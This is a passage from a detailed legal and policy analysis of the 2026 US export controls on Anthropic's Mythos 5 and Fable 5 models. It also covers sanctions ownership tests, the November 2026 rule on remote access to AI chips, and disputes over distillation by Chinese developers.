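Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June. In another letter on 26 June, quoted by Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the work had "yielded significant progress". Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees or to its own. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* put the number of organisations at around 100. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place.

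The exemption for foreign employees allowed an engineer at a listed company to use Mythos 5 without a licence even if she was a foreign citizen, while a Canadian hospital that was not on the list needed one. By late June, officials seem to have cared more about which organisation controlled the access than about the user's nationality. The first letter had not made this distinction.

On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the 12 June controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him citing the Bureau's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that someone would pass them on to a forbidden user. The Financial Times, cited by Engadget, reported that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively. Fortune (2026) reported on 1 July that Anthropic had restored access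 to Fable 5 worldwide.

### Two legal grounds, each with a gap

Commerce relied first on section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act. Congress wrote the section so that Commerce could control emerging technologies essential to national security before they reached the ordinary control lists. It allows Commerce to impose interim controls, for example by informing a company that it needs a licence, so a letter was a permitted method.

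The difficulty is that Section 4817 applies to technologies the government has already identified through an interagency process with a public comment period. In a letter published as Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what authority it had to bypass it. Commerce could point to a 2018 notice in which it sought comments on AI as one of several possible emerging technologies, but seeking comments on whether to control a broad field is very different from identifying two products.

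The second ground was section 744.22 of the regulations. It lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user, or serve a military-intelligence purpose, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. This is an end-use control, which depends on who will use an item and for what. Commerce can apply it without public comment, but normally uses it narrowly. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* described is-informed letters as fairly regular in the chip trade with China, where they usually require a licence for dealings with named parties.

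Canada, Japan and France are not on the section 744.22 list, yet the letter covered all their citizens. The government's best reply is that a control limited to China would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence service could rent an account through a company in Toronto or disguise its location. There is some evidence of danger. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported abilities gave the finding of risk a factual basis in the public record. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentioned a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic says nobody raised this with it.

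But nearly anything useful can be resold, so if the possibility of diversion justifies requiring a licence for every foreign person everywhere, the list of countries in section 744.22 has almost no effect. Commerce would at least need to explain why a narrower control would fail, and Lutnick's letter contained no explanation.

The June order imposed a worldwide control without the identification process, and using both grounds together does not justify that. Section 4817 could support a worldwide control, but only after that process. Section 744.22 allows a quick letter without it, but only to deal with military intelligence in the listed countries.

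### What Commerce had said about the cloud

Even if Commerce had sound grounds for requiring a licence, it could do so only for an export, re-export or transfer. For years it had told companies that remote access was none of these. In a 2009 advisory opinion, it concluded that providing computing power over a network was not subject to the regulations. In 2011, it concluded that a cloud provider did not need deemed-export licences for its foreign network administrators, because the provider was not the exporter of the data its customers stored. A 2014 opinion reaffirmed the 2009 position.

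Commerce took the same view of software. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a company could let foreigners abroad use a program on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Using Fable 5 in a web browser would seem to meet these conditions, unless an answer contained controlled technology.

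Advisory opinions answer particular companies' questions, and Commerce may change its position, but the opinions still matter in court. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the Supreme Court held that judges may defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own ambiguous rule, but rarely when a new reading causes unfair surprise. A letter that contradicts three earlier opinions and sets a ninety-minute deadline looks very much like unfair surprise.

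The strongest argument for treating access as a release is distillation, which means training a new model on the answers of an existing one. A rival that asks enough questions can reproduce some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights, and Anthropic has complained that DeepSeek and other foreign developers do this. Harvard Law Review responded that the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports, even though engineers can work backwards from it to something like the source code. If the possibility of laborious extraction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make chat access one.

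Distillation can be easier to carry out at scale than reverse engineering, so the practical danger may be greater. That is a reason to write a new rule on access, but it does not show that a customer who asks Fable 5 for a recipe has received the model's technology.

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that was pending when Lutnick sent his letter, would amend the 2018 statute to let Commerce regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that Commerce did not already have this power. Courts usually give little weight to bills that Congress has not passed, since legislators sometimes propose a bill to confirm a power that an agency already has. Commerce's later conduct is somewhat better evidence. When it addressed foreign companies' use of rented computing power in November 2026, it tied the licence requirement to the export of the chips and left the basic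 position on cloud access partly in place.

The Treasury might have had a better claim to control the service. Its sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud-based services, because its emergency powers extend to many kinds of transactions besides exports. But Congress exempted "informational materials" from those powers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

### The government's defence

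Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau, defended the order before the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, in testimony reported by S&P Global (2026). He said that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but Commerce does not need their formal agreement before telling a company that it needs a licence. Asked about the report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the alarm, Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said it rested on the government's own assessment, and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit within Commerce that tests frontier models.

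Kessler's answer about the procedure works for section 744.22, but it doesn't address section 4817, where the interagency process comes before any control and considers whether the technology belongs under the section. If Commerce had relied only on section 744.22, the lack of a review would have been a much weaker objection, but Commerce's only basis for a worldwide order would have been the risk of diversion.

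The argument for the policy is stronger than the argument for its legal basis. Hoefer distinguished two ways of deciding when to control a model. Under the first, the government asks how much the model adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic took this approach in its defence when it argued that other public models had the abilities that worried officials. Under the second, a dangerous capability is enough to justify control, even if other models also have it. Hoefer thought the second approach easier to defend than its critics admit, because nobody can take back a capability once it has spread, and a government that waits for proof may act too late.

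Neither approach fully explains an order against a single company. If having a capability was enough to justify the order, Commerce should have checked every comparable model for it. Commerce needed evidence that other models could not do the same things if it issued the order because Fable 5 was more dangerous. The Center may have had such evidence, but the government has not published any that would let outsiders compare Fable 5 with its competitors.

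### Legion LegalTech v. United States

The only known court challenge came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026) and asked the judge to cancel the order. The company also signalled that it would seek an injunction (The Next Web, 2026).

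Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5 and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). The argument about authority matters because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from the statute companies normally use to challenge arbitrary agency decisions. A challenger therefore has to show that Commerce lacked the power to act or violated the Constitution. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials, which raises free speech questions that courts have not settled for AI.

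Another possible defence was the exemption for published software. Harvard Law Review called this defence plausible for Anthropic because so many people could use Fable 5. But it fits poorly with the stronger argument that access is not an export because users never receive the model. If that is right, Anthropic has not published the model by letting people use it.

Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case was about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning". No judge ruled on that question. Under the law as it stood in June, Legion had a good argument that remote access was not an export. An immediate injunction would have been less certain, because judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive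 on national security, as the D.C. Circuit had shown in April when it refused to suspend Anthropic's supply chain designation.

### One firm, two employees

Suppose an engineering firm in Houston subscribes to Fable 5. One of its engineers is a Canadian who works from Calgary, and another is an Indian citizen who works in the Houston office on a work visa. Whether either engineer's access counts as an export depends on what that engineer receives.

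| What the employee receives | The engineer in Calgary | The Indian citizen in Houston |
|---|---|---|
| The model's unpublished source code | Export to Canada | Deemed export to India |
| A copy of its unpublished weights | Export to Canada | Deemed export to India if weights are technology, but not if they are object code |
| An answer containing controlled technology | Export to Canada | Deemed export to India |
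| Ordinary remote access | No export under the earlier opinions, but an export under the June letter | No release under the earlier opinions, but a deemed export under the June letter |

Before 12 June, both employees could use Fable 5 for ordinary work without a licence. The letter would have required Anthropic to obtain one for each of them. Anthropic would still have needed a licence for the engineer in Calgary if the engineer had been an American citizen, because the letter covered every destination as well as every foreign person. If the colleague in Houston had held a green card, she could legally have kept using the model. But all the firm's staff lost access when Anthropic switched the models off.

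The letter of 26 June would have let both employees use Mythos 5, but only if the firm was on the list. A Canadian subsidiary might not have qualified, since it is a separate legal entity from its parent. The letter did not cover Fable 5, which neither employee could use until Anthropic restored it on 1 July.

If Commerce issued a similar order with more notice, the firm might be able to keep the model available to some of its staff. It would have to know each user's citizenship and location, which few companies record for a software subscription. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls of this kind. An employer that collects this information should also use it carefully, because American law restricts discrimination by citizenship in hiring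 and firing.

### A voluntary process, and the threat of another letter

Ten days before the letter, on 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary process in which developers could give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials would also choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early. The order expressly avoided a licensing system. David Sacks, then the White House's chief AI adviser, thought licensing would help the largest developers capture their regulator.

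Anthropic already had an agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test models before release, and it had worked with the government on Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. Taking part in voluntary testing did not protect it from a mandatory order three days after launch.

OpenAI was more cautious with its next model. On 26 June it announced that it had shown the government what the model could do and, at the government's request, would at first release it only to a few trusted partners, whose names it had shared with officials. *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026) described this as letting the administration screen users, which goes further than giving it a list of names. OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step, and Axios reported that the company considered the government's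 reviews unsustainable.

OpenAI's release was limited to a small group chosen with the government's knowledge, as Anthropic's was that same day. But OpenAI had received no public order, so customers had nothing to challenge. When Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to take part, Kessler answered that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". The process is formally voluntary, but a developer facing that threat is unlikely to refuse just after seeing a competitor lose its two best products for more than two weeks.

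### The end of category 4E091

The Commerce Department once had a general rule for models, but it covered only weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added a technology category, 4E091, to the main control list. It required a licence to send unpublished weights abroad if training the model had taken at least 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to JD Supra. The rule did not cover open-weight models.

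In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation, but Category 4E091 remained in the regulations until November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally rescinded the rule and noted that it had never been enforced. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists 4E091 among the provisions removed on 19 November.

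Although the category has been removed, unpublished weights remain subject to the general rules, including the embargoes and end-use controls, and Commerce can still send an is-informed letter. But developers now have no published threshold for determining in advance when a model needs a licence. The administration rejected a general rule as too burdensome, then imposed a stricter control on one company in June.

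A general rule is slower, and 4E091 showed its main weakness, which is that a threshold based on computing power can miss a dangerous model trained with little of it and catch a harmless one trained with a lot. But companies can read a rule, comment on it and plan for it, and it applies equally to their competitors. Mayer Brown suggested a middle course, in which Commerce would identify the technical features that worry it and publish a temporary control under 0Y521, a holding category for items not yet on the main list. Any licensing system for weights would also need to deal with free speech. Vagle (2026) considered it unclear whether weights are speech and argued for building in First Amendment protections regardless, in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*.

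### Telling the government first

Anthropic and OpenAI handled their next known security problem without a public order. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, they disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely "on what to disclose and when". The government had mentioned the discoveries in its own announcement on 2 December. The companies restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

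The export rules fit these findings much better than they fit the use of Fable 5. An unpublished method for attacking a cipher is information that one person can give to another. Emailing it from San Francisco to a colleague in London would be an export, and explaining it to a foreign colleague in the same office could be a deemed export. Whether either needed a licence would depend on how Commerce classified the method. Publishing the method would generally take it outside the rules, but would also make it available to attackers. Anthropic and OpenAI restricted access inside their companies, which reduced the danger of a leak and, whether or not they intended it, the risk of an unlicensed deemed export.

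The companies had good reasons to go to the government first, regardless of what happened in June. Researchers who find a serious security flaw commonly warn those who can fix it before telling the public, and the government runs many of the systems at risk. The Fable order may also have made the companies more willing to consult on timing, though neither has said so. Outsiders cannot tell whether Commerce also sent an is-informed letter, because such letters are confidential.

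## Sanctions, ownership tests and rented computing

The June letter restricted two products for every foreign user. Most restrictions that follow from a war or a rivalry apply only to certain customers, such as a sanctioned bank, a company in Russia, or any business whose parent has its head office in China. Developers sell to millions of accounts over the internet, so they need a fact they can check about each customer. That fact differs from rule to rule, and a customer that one rule forbids may be acceptable under another.

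### Restrictions on people and restrictions on things

Sanctions determine whom a person may deal with, while export controls determine where an item may go and for what use. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which administers American sanctions, can bar Americans from selling anything to a listed bank, even an hour of consulting. The Commerce Department's export rules still apply to an item after it leaves the country. If a Malaysian company resells American AI chips to a buyer in Thailand, the sale may need a US licence even though no American takes part in it.

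The two systems also treat mistakes differently. OFAC can fine a company that dealt with a sanctioned party without realising it. Many end-use controls apply only to someone with "knowledge" of the forbidden use. In export law, that includes deliberate ignorance and awareness of a high probability that the use will occur. A developer therefore has good reason to check every customer's name against the sanctions list, but can limit detailed questions about use to large or suspicious orders.

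### Four tests for a forbidden customer

| Test | Rules that use it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where the customer is | The EU's ban on AI services to Russian companies; developers' lists of supported countries | A subsidiary abroad, or a user who disguises their location |
| The user's nationality | Deemed-export rules; the June letter on Claude | An American employee of a hostile company |
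| Who owns the customer, and how much | The Treasury's fifty percent rule; Anthropic's 2025 bar on Chinese-owned firms | A 49 per cent owner who in practice runs the company |
| Where the ultimate parent has its head office | US controls on AI chips | A corporate group that moves its head office |

Since November 2023, anyone supplying an advanced AI chip has needed a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent (the company at the top of its corporate group) has its head office in Macau or in Country Group D:5. This applies wherever the buyer is located. Country Group D:5 is the Commerce Department's list of countries under a US arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Iran and North Korea, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). In guidance dated 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that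 the licence requirement still applied even though the Bureau was not enforcing the Biden-era diffusion rule.

Suppose a Chinese citizen runs an AI company in Singapore, and a Shanghai technology group owns 45 per cent of it. The company passes a location test aimed at China and a majority-ownership test. It probably also passes the headquarters test, because the Shanghai group is a large shareholder but not the parent. If the group buys another 10 per cent, the company fails the ownership and headquarters tests, even though its staff, office and product have not changed. The chief executive's citizenship matters only under a nationality test, and most software suppliers never ask about it.

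### The Treasury's fifty percent rule

A company can be subject to American sanctions without appearing on any list. Under guidance that OFAC issued in August 2014, sanctions that block a person's property also block any company in which one or more blocked persons together own 50 per cent or more, directly or indirectly. A short ownership chain shows how far this reaches:

- A sanctioned businessman owns 50 per cent of Alpha, a holding company. Alpha is blocked.
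- Alpha owns 40 per cent of Beta, and a sanctioned bank owns another 10 per cent. Together they hold 50 per cent, so Beta is blocked.
- Beta owns 50 per cent of Gamma, a software company in Dubai that wants to buy access to an American model. Gamma is blocked too.

Once blocked persons own half of a company, OFAC counts all of that company's stake in the next one. An American developer therefore may not sell to Gamma without a licence, even though people under no sanctions hold 85 per cent of it if the stakes are multiplied along the chain. By the same calculation, the businessman has a 10 per cent interest and the bank has 5 per cent.

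If the bank had owned only 9 per cent of Beta, blocked persons would have held 49 per cent, and neither Beta nor Gamma would have been blocked. This would be true even if the businessman chose Beta's directors, because OFAC's rule depends on ownership, not control, although OFAC advises caution with companies that blocked persons control. EU sanctions also take control into account, so a developer's Irish subsidiary might have to refuse a customer that its American parent could serve.

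Gamma would probably sign up with a company name, a payment card and an address in Dubai. To find Alpha and the bank, the developer would have to search a commercial ownership database or ask Gamma, which could lie. That much checking makes sense for a contract worth millions but not for a $20 subscription, so developers accept some risk on small accounts.

Commerce adopted a similar test for its Entity List in September 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that the rule extended the restrictions on listed companies to foreign affiliates in which they owned at least 50 per cent, individually or in aggregate. The government had described the rule as closing a security gap, but six weeks later it suspended it for a year as part of a trade deal that followed a meeting between President Trump and President Xi in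 South Korea, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026, but PRIA's *Closed-Door Talks on Exporting Cutting-Edge Tech* lists an extension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can still buy some controlled items through an unlisted subsidiary, unless another rule forbids the sale.

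### What the war in Ukraine added

After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Western governments began to restrict ordinary business services as well as banks, weapons and oil technology. In June 2024 OFAC banned Americans from providing IT consultancy and design services to anyone in Russia, effective 12 September. It also banned support and cloud services for business management software and for software used to design and manufacture products. The Commerce Department restricted supplies of the software itself.

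These American measures do not mention AI models. A model built into a company's accounting system or design software would probably fall under the ban on cloud services, but a general chatbot fits the wording less well. A developer that adapted a model for a Russian factory might be providing IT consultancy even if the model itself was not covered.

The EU's nineteenth package of sanctions against Russia, adopted on 23 October 2025, explicitly restricts AI services. The European Commission's *EU adopts 19th package of sanctions against Russia* (2025) described the package as adding pressure on Russia's war economy. The package includes Regulation 2025/2033, which amends the EU's main sanctions regulation on Russia, according to Arendt's *EU adopts 19th package of restrictive measures against Russia* (2025). Crowell & Moring's *EU Adopts 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia* (2025) lists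 the newly restricted services as "access to models or platforms for their training, fine-tuning and inference", along with high-performance and quantum computing. High-performance computing includes renting graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models. The restriction took effect on 25 November 2025. Chambers and Partners' *EU Releases 19th Sanctions Package Against Russia and Belarus* describes it in nearly the same words and places it in Article 5n, which already banned other business services.

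Inference means running a trained model to get answers, so the ban covers a Moscow law firm's chatbot subscription as well as a laboratory's training run. It applies to any amount of computing, with or without a link to the military. This protects against indirect military help, such as a model drafting contracts for a tank factory and freeing its staff for other work, but it also affects companies that have nothing to do with the war.

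The ban covers the Russian government and Russian entities, so it does not appear to cover an individual who uses a chatbot at home. Hill Dickinson's *EU adopts its 19th sanctions package against Russia* notes that suppliers now need prior authorisation to provide any service to the Russian government.

OpenAI and Anthropic did not offer their models in Russia even before the ban, so it mainly turned a commercial choice into a legal duty for their European subsidiaries. The ban on computing services is probably more important. A Russian company can download and run an open-weight model without any supplier's help, but it still needs chips, and it can no longer rent them from a European data centre.

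### The rule of 19 November 2026

Washington faced the same problem on a larger scale with China. American rules stopped Chinese companies from buying the best AI chips, but they could still rent them in another country. CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update* described how iFlyTek, a Chinese AI company under US restrictions, rented access to Nvidia's A100 chips through third parties. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* called remote access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies.

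Commerce's interim final rule, in force since 19 November, is meant to close this route. Interim final rules take effect before public comment, and this one is open for comment until 19 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council. "Super Intelligence" is the term the Trump administration now uses for AI. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

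The rule regulates the supply of chips to companies that rent out computing, not the rental itself. A supplier needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), the measure of computing power in US chip rules, to companies from Macau or Country Group D:5. A company is from one of these places if it or its ultimate parent has its head office there. Commerce decides applications case by case. A data centre in Norway or Japan counts if it serves such customers, although Johnson described the restrictions as applying to data centres in embargoed countries.

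An operator cannot avoid the threshold by dividing a customer's work among several buildings, because the rule adds together "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest. Suppliers also cannot use the exemption that usually covers foreign-made products with little American content.

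A change of user can also trigger the licence requirement. Suppose an operator in Johor, Malaysia, lawfully buys 5,000 chips to serve a Japanese carmaker. When the carmaker leaves, the operator rents 1,000 of them to a company from Shenzhen. The chips stay where they are, but the change of user counts as an in-country transfer, so the operator needs a licence. It needs one even if it bought the chips second-hand and never dealt with the American exporter.

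Operators that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Those that don't must stop or "face future export restrictions". That phrase refers more clearly to limits on their supply of new chips than to punishment for past conduct. Punishment would be hard to justify, since Commerce had said for years that renting out computing power was not an export. Morrison Foerster says the rule's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are contestable.

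The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products an app shows its users. The Bureau of Industry and Security considers these systems less of a threat to national security. According to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026), the exemption comes with reporting duties. It spares Chinese shopping and social media companies, but it will be hard to police. Chips used to rank videos can later be used to train a language model, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to see the switch.

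A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. The Bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies whose ultimate parent is American are exempt if the supplier files reports (monthly, according to Stan). An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Singapore without waiting for the licence a local competitor would need. The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise, but it also gives them a commercial advantage.

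The rule covers exports to foreign data centres and transfers within foreign countries, so it does not require a licence for chips that stay in Virginia, even if a Chinese company rents them. The Remote Access Security Act, which would let Commerce close this gap, passed the House of Representatives on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

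The rule can apply to developers as well as cloud providers. The Bureau's text covers "direct or indirect access" to computing power and mentions running models as well as training them. If a developer served a Chinese-owned company from a data centre in Japan, the company would be using the chips indirectly. Few customers would use enough computing power to reach the threshold, but a developer that dedicated a large cluster to a single customer would need legal advice.

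### How many chips reach the threshold

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. A customer therefore exceeds 12,000,000 TPP with about 760 H100s.

Two official figures support the calculation. The diffusion rule gave many countries a quota of 790,000,000 TPP. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equated this with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip. In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security listed Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples of chips below 21,000 TPP. The table uses the manufacturers' advertised speeds.

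| Chip | Approximate TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,900 | 575 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 335 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 140,000 to 200,000 | 61 to 86 |

The range for Rubin reflects Nvidia's separate figures for training and inference. A standard rack holds 72 of these chips, so a single rack would exceed the threshold on the inference figure but not the training figure. The number of chips a Chinese company can rent freely will keep falling as chips improve, unless Commerce raises the threshold.

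Computing below the threshold is enough to train a model that was impressive in 2024, but not to train at the largest scale. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips, which calculate as fast as H100s. With 760 such chips, the run would have taken about five months. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the abandoned diffusion rule would have controlled a model's weights, would take more than five years on the same chips if they worked at 40 per cent of their top speed.

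TPP measures speed, not the total amount of work. A company that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the threshold, yet gets far more computing than one that rents 1,000 for a day. A company could also rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators. That would be awkward for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange data, but it would work well for answering users' questions, since each question can go to a different site. The rule will therefore probably limit training more effectively than the use of trained models.

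### Restrictions that companies add themselves

Developers had been turning away Chinese customers long before the November rule. OpenAI began blocking access to its API from China in July 2024, using a location test, but Microsoft continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible customers there through its cloud.

In September 2025 Anthropic went further and barred any company, wherever it operates, that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies with head offices in unsupported regions such as China. Its terms already excluded those regions, but Chinese companies could sign up through subsidiaries elsewhere. Anthropic argued that Chinese law could force such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that they could use Claude to help China's military or to build competing models through distillation.

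The new bar resembles the Treasury's rule but differs in two ways. Anthropic's numerical test does not cover a joint venture that is exactly half Chinese-owned, while the Treasury's rule does cover a company that is exactly half owned by blocked persons. Anthropic's bar also applies to companies whose owners are on no government list, so the German subsidiary of a family-owned toy maker in Guangzhou may not use Claude even though the toy maker has done nothing to attract sanctions.

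No law required Anthropic to impose this bar. A supplier is generally free to choose its business customers, and Anthropic could act faster than a legislature. But an excluded customer has nobody to appeal to, and the company can change the bar whenever it likes. Amodei has said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party cost Anthropic several hundred million dollars in revenue. Anthropic probably believes in the policy if it gave up that much, although the policy also hinders competitors.

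The bar works best against companies that are honest about who owns them. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. An ownership test cannot stop a customer who gives a false name, so the developer has to look for suspicious patterns of use.

### The advisory on distillation

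On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies also accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers to use it to build competing models. A customer that does so has broken its contract, and may have committed fraud if it used false identities.

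The advisory was a warning and did not prohibit anyone from dealing with the six companies. Even if Commerce put them on the Entity List, its earlier opinions would still allow them to use a chatbot in the ordinary way. Treasury sanctions would end paid access to models, but sanctioning Alibaba would also cause enormous disruption because so many American businesses trade through it.

In talks in July, Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026). They are right that it is standard, since American developers use it to make smaller versions of their own models. But the complaint is about taking a competitor's answers through fake accounts and against its terms.

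How much distillation has helped China is less clear. Reuters quoted an unnamed US official saying Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Neither side is neutral. Even if the official is right, limits on rented chips would do little to prevent distillation, because the American developer's own computers produce the answers used for it.

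### Do these rules slow a rival?

Limits on computing power probably have some effect. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Chinese companies probably would not have rented chips through intermediaries if equally good ones had been available at home. Calculations based on the November threshold also suggest that the rule would prevent the largest training runs on rented foreign chips if operators obeyed it.

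But nobody has shown how large the effect will be. The Bureau's announcement gives no estimate of how much computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, so outsiders cannot tell how much the rule would remove. Companies may also respond by smuggling chips, buying Chinese ones or finding more efficient methods. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with an earlier version of the controls.

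The best-known suspected case of evasion is Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Johnson cited reports of $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. If these suspicions, which no court has confirmed, are correct, a rule on renting would not have been enough, because the chips themselves went to China. The new licence requirement for Singapore targets that problem more directly, but it depends on officials identifying the true buyer.

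The rule burdens many companies that are not Chinese. Data-centre operators must investigate their customers' ownership, and an operator that cannot get a licence by February may have to break a contract. The Institute for Security and Technology recognised a trade-off between security and commercial competitiveness. China's Commerce Ministry warned of unspecified countermeasures the day after the US Commerce Department released the rule, and a Foreign Ministry spokesperson promised to "do what is necessary", according to EconoTimes. China's blocking laws could also create legal trouble in China for a company that complies with the American rule.

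American policy on chip sales also weakens the case for restricting rentals. Since January 2026, Commerce has reviewed applications to export the H200 from the United States to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) kept that presumption for Chinese companies' sites in other countries. A Shanghai company is therefore more likely to get a licence for H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur.

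Restricting rented computing more tightly than chip exports is hard to defend as a way to slow China down. A data centre operator in Kuala Lumpur can disconnect a Chinese customer within minutes if US policy changes, but nobody can recall a chip that is already in Shanghai. The US government can correctly reply that a rental hides the real user and that an export licence can carry conditions. But it could also attach conditions to a rental licence, and these would be much easier to enforce.

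## Conflicting commands from different states

If a data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur disconnects a Chinese customer to satisfy the US government, the customer may sue the operator's corporate group in a Chinese court. The operator faces a true conflict of duties only if obeying one state's law means breaking another's. Two states' bans on the same sale do not conflict, because the company can obey both by not selling.

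A company may refuse a sanctioned customer because it fears losing American clients or banks, even though no law that binds it requires the refusal. Such commercial pressure normally does not excuse a broken contract, though a legal ban may. Secondary sanctions fall between commercial pressure and a legal ban. The United States threatens to impose these penalties on foreign companies that deal with a sanctioned party, even when the deal has no American connection.

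### How blocking laws work

A blocking law forbids companies to comply with another state's sanctions. The EU adopted its blocking statute in November 1996, after the United States extended its Cuba embargo to foreign companies. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights group Al-Haq, explains that the statute bars EU persons from complying, directly or indirectly, with the foreign measures listed in its annex. These are American measures on Cuba and Iran. The statute leaves companies free to obey any other foreign law. A company can ask the European Commission for permission to comply with a listed measure if refusing would seriously damage its interests. An American developer's Irish subsidiary counts as an EU person, but the developer itself does not.

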